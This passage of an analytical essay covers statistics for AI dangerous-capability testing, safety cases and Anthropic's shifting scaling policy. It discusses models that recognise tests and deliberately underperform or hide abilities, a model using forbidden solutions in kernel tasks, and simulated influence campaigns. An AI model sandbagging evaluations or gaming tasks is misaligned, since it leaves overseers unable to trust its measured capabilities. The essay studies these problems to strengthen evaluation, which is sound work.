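Retesting is also less useful here than for confirming an alert. If the evaluator reruns a failed category and counts the better result, a category whose risk is at its level has two chances to pass, and the chance of wrongly passing it rises from 5% to almost 10%.

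### Stopping as soon as the results are clear

An evaluator can use fewer prompts by checking the results during the test, as long as they fix the stopping rule in advance. Wald's sequential probability ratio test does this by comparing two possible failure rates after every prompt. For the invented suite, these could be 5% (the level) and 2% (the rate of an acceptable model).

The evaluator keeps a running score. Each safe response adds ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.031, and each failure subtracts ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.916. The category passes if the score reaches an upper boundary and fails if it reaches a lower one. With α as the chance of wrongly passing a category at 5% and β as the chance of wrongly failing one at 2%, *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the boundaries as

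upper = ln((1 − β)/α), lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

Clearing Model A in 80% of runs requires a β of about 1.1% per category, since 0.989^20 is 0.80. With α at 5%, the boundaries are 2.98 and −4.46. A category without failures passes after 96 prompts, and each failure requires about 30 more safe responses to offset it. Model A would need an average of about 240 prompts per category instead of 554.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test when the capability is absent. The size of the reduction depends on the two error limits. If the evaluator tested a single category and accepted a 20% chance of wrongly failing it, the sequential test would need about 160 prompts on average, about a third fewer than the 234 a fixed test would need.

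A category with a true rate between 2% and 5% can take much longer to test, because its score drifts slowly or not at all. The evaluator should set a maximum number of prompts and fail any category that reaches it without a result. This keeps the chance of wrongly passing a category at or below 5%.

The choice of the two rates also affects the guarantee. If the evaluator set them on either side of the level, at 3% and 7%, a category with an unacceptable true rate of 6% would pass more than 10% of the time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which covers assisted and automated driving, warns that both rates have to be stricter than the acceptable threshold for this reason. It also calls one published method of choosing the alternative rate arbitrary, although the choice greatly affects the amount of testing.

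### One joint claim or 20 separate claims

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for the number of capabilities tested, using the Bonferroni and Simes methods, while Berger makes no correction. The two approaches are compatible because they support different claims. Berger's rule supports only the claim that every category is below its level, and the evaluator makes no claim if any category fails. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's setting, the evaluator may conclude that some capabilities are absent even if others are not.

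Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 5% in all 20 categories, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing its category. The chance that all 20 pass is practically zero, so Berger's rule would almost never wrongly pass the model. But at least one category would pass in 64% of runs, and a report that listed every passing category as safe would then contain at least one false claim.

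To limit that chance to 5%, the Bonferroni correction allows each test a 0.25% chance of error. A category then needs 117 prompts without a failure to pass, instead of 59. With only 100 prompts, no category could pass, because a model with a true failure rate of 5% would have a 0.6% chance of showing no failures, which is above the 0.25% limit.

Simes' method ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on up to the largest, which it compares with 0.05. If any p-value is at or below its threshold, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that all 20 categories have reached their levels. A related method by Hochberg identifies which categories are below their levels. If even the largest p-value is at most 0.05, the evaluator can conclude that all 20 are below, so Hochberg's method gives the same result as Berger's rule whenever every category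 passes. Unlike Berger's rule, it requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

An evaluator who has tested only the joint claim can easily make separate claims by mistake. If 19 of 20 categories pass and one fails, the evaluator can no longer claim that every risk is below its level. An evaluator who announced that the other 19 risks had been ruled out would be making 19 separate claims, and each would need the stricter test.

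Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were too small for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, if there are no successes in 50 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%. If the policy depends on a rate below 1%, no result from 50 attempts could have supported it.

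A correction is also necessary when any one of several test results is enough to clear a model. Suppose a harm requires three skills, each with its own test, and the evaluator clears the model if any test shows that a skill is missing. A dangerous model has all three skills. If each test has a 5% chance of failing to detect its skill, the chance of wrongly clearing the model can reach 15%. OpenAI's rule for the High cyber level has this structure.

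### Errors that more prompts can't correct

These bounds apply to the model's performance under the test conditions. If the evaluator's tools and prompts bring out only a fraction s of the successes that a better method would, the upper bound after n attempts without success is about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, better scaffolding raised the success rate by a factor of about 14. With that gap, 59 attempts without success would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 70%.

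Kaur recommends measuring the strength of a method with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability being tested. The evaluator also needs to know how often the method produces harmful output from an acceptable model. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to find nothing with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report these success rates.

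Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in such a campaign as a separate attempt. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign. To get a second independent result, the evaluator would have to start again with another expert or a new random seed, without using anything learned in the first.

A positive control doesn't reveal whether the model under test is hiding an ability. Let h be the probability that a dangerous model recognises the test and deliberately fails every task. If it otherwise succeeds with probability p on each attempt,

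P(no successes in n attempts) = h + (1 − h)(1 − p)^n,

which never falls below h. If h is 10%, an evaluator who clears the model after seeing no successes has at least a 10% chance of being wrong about a dangerous model, even after a million attempts.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally, on theoretical grounds, that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can hide an ability by behaving exactly like a model that lacks it. The evaluator then can't tell the two apart from behaviour alone. Trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't help, although using a more discerning evaluator might. The paper predicts that adding random noise to the concealing model's weights should bring back the answers it was hiding, which would give evaluators evidence beyond its ordinary behaviour.

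Unrepresentative tasks cause a different problem. Kaur describes an extreme case where a model fails on only one kind of request. If that kind is almost absent from the test but makes up most of real use, the model can pass the test without a failure and still fail almost constantly in use. The zero-failure bound, though correct for the test prompts, would not apply to real use.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart likewise argue that tests can't set an upper bound on what a model can do. A statistical bound can support a verdict of safety only with extra assumptions.

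### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It lets developers state these assumptions openly and defend them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes four kinds of argument: the system isn't capable of serious harm, control measures prevent the harm, the system reliably avoids causing it, or other AI systems have verified that it won't. Clearing a model because every capability is below its level relies on the first kind, an inability argument.

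*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer first identifies ways the model could cause harm, starting with those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. It then chooses specific tasks to stand in for each capability, called proxy tasks, and tests the model on them. The results should show that the model can't help an attacker perform as well as a more skilled class of attacker. The developer must also explain why the tests are sufficient evidence.

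Choosing easier proxy tasks can partly solve the problem of representativeness. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on some measure of a model's risk in a particular deployment. The proxy tasks in such an evaluation may include easier components of the dangerous task. If a model can't do an easy component that every version of the attack requires, it can't do the whole attack alone, so the tasks needn't be a random sample. Gemini 3 Pro's 13 multi-stage attacks can't be used this way.

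A margin can allow for weak elicitation. If the developer assumes that better methods could multiply the success rate by up to 14, it has to show a measured rate below 5%/14, or 0.36%, to claim a true rate below 5%. That takes about 840 attempts without a success instead of 59. The factor of 14 is hard to justify, because a developer can measure the gap between its own methods, but someone may find a much better one after release. Where tests are slow or expensive, running 840 independent tasks may also be impractical.

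This kind of margin doesn't cover deliberate underperformance, because a model that completely hides a skill scores zero whatever its true success rate. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that tests of dangerous capabilities assume the model is doing its best. A safety case can state this assumption and offer separate evidence for it. The paper distinguishes direct arguments, which test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks a skill the action requires. For manipulation, a realistic direct test needs human participants, but an indirect argument can use tests of skills such as situational awareness and strategic planning.

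*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) similarly separates the claim that a model can't scheme from the claim that it couldn't cause harm even if it did. Evidence that a model can't scheme would make deliberate underperformance less plausible. But this evidence often comes from small samples. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational-awareness challenges. Even if these challenges were random samples, the upper bounds on its success rates would be 75% and 56%. A model able to scheme could also hide that ability in these tests, which makes the argument partly circular. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. As a trivial example, the paper notes that anyone who knows how the early language model GPT-2 was built and trained can conclude that it can't process audio.

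Stated assumptions are useful only if readers can check them. The online post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. It also argues that the companies do too little to elicit their models' abilities, and share too little information for outsiders to judge how much this matters.

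*Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on arguments that a model is unable to cause serious harm, and that these inability arguments would become less important as models crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI can no longer make such an argument about Astra's cyber risk, because it concluded that the model was at the Critical level. A safety case for Astra has to argue instead that safeguards and restricted access will prevent serious harm.

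## Setting the rule by the cost of each error

The 5% error limits in the earlier calculations are a convention, and they stay the same whether the harm is an insult or an epidemic. An evaluator who can put a cost on each error can derive the rule from those costs instead. Let P be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm, such as the benefits lost when a release is delayed, and C_m the cost of a missed danger. Flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_f, and clearing it has an expected cost of P × C_m. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

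P > C_f/(C_f + C_m).

The probability of danger at which an evaluator should flag a model depends only on how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the evaluator should flag the model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, is enough. If it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.1% is enough.

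### One category with a 2% prior

To find P, the evaluator needs a prior, which is the probability of danger before the test. Suppose a category's true failure rate is either 2% or 8%, and the prior probability of 8% is 2%. After k failures in 100 prompts, the odds of danger are the prior odds (2 to 98) multiplied by the likelihood ratio,

(0.08/0.02)^k × (0.92/0.98)^(100 − k),

which measures how much more likely that count is at a rate of 8% than at 2%. Each extra failure multiplies the odds by about 4.3.

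| Failures in 100 prompts | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the true rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 11 | 18% |
| 7 | 46 | 48% |
| 8 | 196 | 80% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should flag the category at eight or more failures. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the evaluator should flag it at five or more, even though a category with five failures is still about 95% likely to be acceptable.

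Levels five and six have almost the same expected cost, since 4.9% is barely above 4.8%. A level of eight, which the Bonferroni correction gave for the invented suite, has about twice the expected cost of either because it misses the dangerous category so often. When two levels are this close, a retest is usually more useful than debating which one to choose.

The formula doesn't specify whose losses to count. A developer bears most of the loss from a delayed release, but other people may bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, a ratio of 20 falls to two, and the level rises from five failures to seven.

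### How the prior replaces a multiplicity correction

This calculation includes no separate correction for the number of categories, because the prior already accounts for it. If each of 20 independent categories has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 33%. If the evaluator divides the same harms into 100 narrower categories, the overall chance is still 33%, so the prior for each category falls to about 0.4%. The level then rises from eight failures to nine if the two errors are equally bad, and from five to seven if a miss is 20 times as bad. The Bonferroni correction also raises the level as the number of tests grows.

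The two methods differ if the 80 extra categories cover new harms, each with its own 2% chance of danger. A suite of 100 categories would then produce more false positives but also contain more real dangers. The level for each category should therefore stay the same, but the Bonferroni correction would raise it.

If the decision is whether to release the whole model, the evaluator also has to combine the probabilities from all the categories. Suppose four categories have four failures each and the other 16 have two each. Each category has at most a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, but the chance that at least one is dangerous is 5.7%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should flag the model, even though no category would be flagged on its own.

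The weak point is the prior itself. The table shows the number of failures from which the evaluator should flag a category.

| Prior probability of danger | Equal costs | A miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 9 | 6 |
| 2% | 8 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 |

A fourfold change in the prior moves the level by about one failure, which makes a large difference to detection with only 100 prompts. A developer who confidently sets the prior at 0.1% would use a level of eight even with a cost ratio of 20, and would then miss a category with an 8% failure rate almost half the time. Earlier models give some guidance on the prior, but a new model may be dangerous because it differs from them.

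More data make the prior less important. With 400 prompts and a cost ratio of 20, the level is 21 failures for a prior of 0.1% and 16 for a prior of 50%. Either level classifies both kinds of category correctly in at least 98% of runs. Where large samples are impractical, the evaluator can publish the likelihood ratio so that readers can apply their own priors and costs.

### Spreading tests over levels of severity

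The cost formula applies to results the evaluator already has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, examine the earlier choice of how to divide a limited testing budget between moderate and severe dangers. They assume that evaluators can order tests on a single scale y, by the severity of the danger they detect, and that each point on the scale has a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which tests there detect a danger that is present. They also assume that the estimate of an AI model's danger is the most severe level that any test detects.

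Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never give false positives, so a test for a danger beyond the model's true level always comes back negative. If the true level is y_t and the threshold that matters is y*, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t.

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can show that the model has crossed the threshold. Once the model is one unit past the threshold, the chance of detection is 86% with a constant sensitivity of 2 and 39% with a constant sensitivity of 0.5.

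In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The weaker testing programme has just under a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing. If the evaluator has few tests for dangers above 6, that chance rises to about 40%, while a programme four times as sensitive up to 6 misses the crossing only about 10% of the time. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

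An evaluator who puts the whole budget into tests for severe dangers underestimates models as they approach the threshold and may have no time to prepare safeguards. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing these tests with tests near the estimated ability of current models. They also warn that a late start requires more investment in less time, because the evaluator knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

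The advice to keep some tests well beyond current AI models is sound, but the mathematical model behind it can't be used to work out how many tests are too many. It has no false positives, so an extra test never does any harm. But in the invented suite, 20 categories were enough to flag an acceptable AI model in 65% of runs. Putting danger on a single scale is also a strong simplification, since an AI model can be advanced in cyberattacks and weak in biology. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they don't estimate sensitivities for any real test suite.

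### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 427-fold speed-up

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability ran out below the threshold that mattered. In February 2026, the company assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, which it defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The system card from Anthropic gives these results, among others:

| Task | Level | Claude Opus 4.6 |
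|---|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels (low-level code for a model's calculations) | 100-fold | 190-fold with the usual scaffold, 427-fold with an experimental one |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower error is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 90% | 66% |
| Second suite of research tasks, weighted average | 0.60 | 0.61 |

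Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to speed up a kernel 200-fold and about 40 hours to speed it up 300-fold. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the best result from slightly less than eight hours of expert work to more than 40. The model also used forbidden solutions in two subtasks of a kernel test, although Anthropic doesn't connect this to the 427-fold result.

Anthropic did not declare the threshold reached, because its levels were meant for ruling the threshold out. A score below the level on the second suite, for example, would have shown that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, while a score above it called for closer scrutiny. This design is defensible because a person can be good at short research tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's job. But once a model exceeds most of the levels, the evaluator needs evidence other than these tests to clear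 it.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do the job. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was zero out of 16.

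The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings, but the card describes no similar check on the other 11, some of whom might have misread the question in the opposite direction. Checking only the yes answers can only lower their number. Anthropic also had not set in advance how many yes answers would stop it from ruling the threshold out. The share of staff who answer yes is not a probability of danger, but if the evaluator used the original five out of 16 as a rough estimate, the cost formula would favour a flag whenever a miss is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

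Anthropic also based its verdict on staff reports that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks and revise its plans, and on records of internal use that showed it failing at tasks entry-level researchers would have found straightforward. The company nevertheless described its position as "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It released the model with the security standard that AI R&D-4 would have required and promised the other requirement, a report on the risk of sabotage. These precautions reduced the harm that could result if the verdict was wrong and the model had reached the threshold.

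The same card reports a change to a warning threshold. In one biology trial, experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles in a real laboratory. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change didn't affect that verdict. Those written with the earlier Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, only about one failure above the old threshold. The new threshold makes a warning about the next model much less likely, so the reasons for the change need as much scrutiny as the trial's result.

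### An inconclusive result on manipulation

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested how well a version without safeguards could run political influence campaigns. In a simulation of several social media platforms, the model could create accounts, post and track its results over several weeks, and it faced obstacles such as account bans. The two scenarios were discouraging people from voting for a candidate and inflaming divisions between demographic groups.

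The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two tiers for harmful manipulation. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build and exploit relationships, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared saturated, meaning scores were so high that it could no longer separate models well, and its targets were simulated rather than human. The second reason is strong because a simulation can show that a model can operate the accounts, but not that real people would believe it. A study with human participants could help answer that question, but running the simulation again would not.

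Saturation is a weaker reason to doubt a high score. If the test is too easy, a model below Tier 2 could score in the Tier 2 range, but a model far above Tier 2 would get a similar score. An evaluator who expects either problem should decide before the test what a high score will mean. Otherwise the developer can take reassurance from a low score and dismiss any high one.

The cost formula has no inconclusive verdict, because the developer must still release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Google and OpenAI apply protections when they can't rule out that a model has reached a given level. Anthropic did the same for known chemical and biological weapons in this card. It treated the model as if it had passed the threshold because it was difficult to say with full confidence whether it had.

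### From binary thresholds to overall risk assessment

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had a more explicit rule. It allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were sufficiently far below the existing thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

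The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified tests for its binary thresholds with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise figure.

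Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It still lists capability thresholds, but some of the safeguards Anthropic considers necessary for each are now recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow if others don't. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering each threat, the safeguards in place and the overall risk. The company must explain in the report whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

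The threshold for AI research also changed. Under version 3.0, a model reaches it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Such an acceleration is closer to the harm Anthropic worries about than a kernel speed-up is, but no task suite measures it directly. In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

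Weighing risks against benefits resembles the expected-cost rule, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish a probability of danger or a cost for each error. Without those numbers, readers can follow the argument but can't calculate what evidence would have reversed its conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem, that developers may disagree greatly about what makes a good risk assessment.

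A change to Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't remove every tier the company uses, because some tiers, including the two for manipulation, remain in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says this framework sets out how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Fixed rules against judgment

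The best argument for judgment is that important evidence often comes from outside the planned tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in 2026, after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A rule based only on preset scores would not have counted that behavior. Judgment can also keep a test that has become too easy from determining the verdict, as it did for Opus 4.6.

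But expert judgment is also noisy. When three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a weapon, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero on a scale from zero to four. Pressure can also bias judgment. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing, in which a developer facing a deadline dismisses an early warning as a false positive, then puts its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

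Some critics accept Anthropic's verdicts but argue that its evaluations no longer provide much assurance. They think the published results for Opus 4.5 were weak evidence on their own, and that the verdict was credible mainly because of outside measurements and the model's similarity to earlier ones. They object that Anthropic could have used its staff survey to conclude that the model was below the threshold even if a quarter of respondents thought it had been reached. They blame the problem partly on Anthropic and partly on the difficulty of measuring such abilities, and they call for longer tasks and more outside review.

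A second criticism is that the change broke promises people had relied on. thezvi argues this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy*, Anthropic's defence is that it had hoped the thresholds would be clear points for the whole industry to act on, but there was a "zone of ambiguity" around them.

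Ambiguous evidence is a good reason to stop treating a score as a verdict, but a weaker reason to leave open how a developer will respond to it. Outside reviewers can limit the developer's discretion if they see the full evidence. Version 3.0 requires external review only when a report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

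### Agreeing on overrides in advance

A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing a rule before testing and stating which reasons would justify overriding it. Good reasons include a confirmed grader error, a leaked answer, or a task the model solved through a fault in the test. The objection that a test "does not reflect the real world" is a poor reason once the results are in, because the developer could have known this before testing.

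The cost formula shows how selective overrides need to be. In the example with a 2% prior, a cost ratio of 20 and a level of five failures, about 27% of flagged categories are dangerous. Because a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, overrides reduce the expected cost only if reviewers overturn false alarms at more than seven times the rate at which they overturn correct flags. Reviewers who overturn half of the false alarms improve the rule if they also overturn 5% of the correct flags, but make it worse if they overturn 10%.

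Anthropic preregistered two conditions for concern in another biology trial of Opus 4.6. Participants with the model had to do significantly better than those with only the internet, and at least some had to succeed fully. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but Anthropic reports that experts did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Readers may think the second condition is too demanding, but they know Anthropic didn't add it after seeing the scores.

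Bova and colleagues further suggest that when tests show steady progress towards a threshold, evaluators should preregister the results they expect if their current estimate of danger is right, and those they expect if it is too low. A surprising score would then count against the estimate, and the developer would find it harder to dismiss the score as a fault in the test. The developer could also publish the fixed rule's verdict alongside its final decision, so that outsiders could see, over several models, how often its overrides favoured release.
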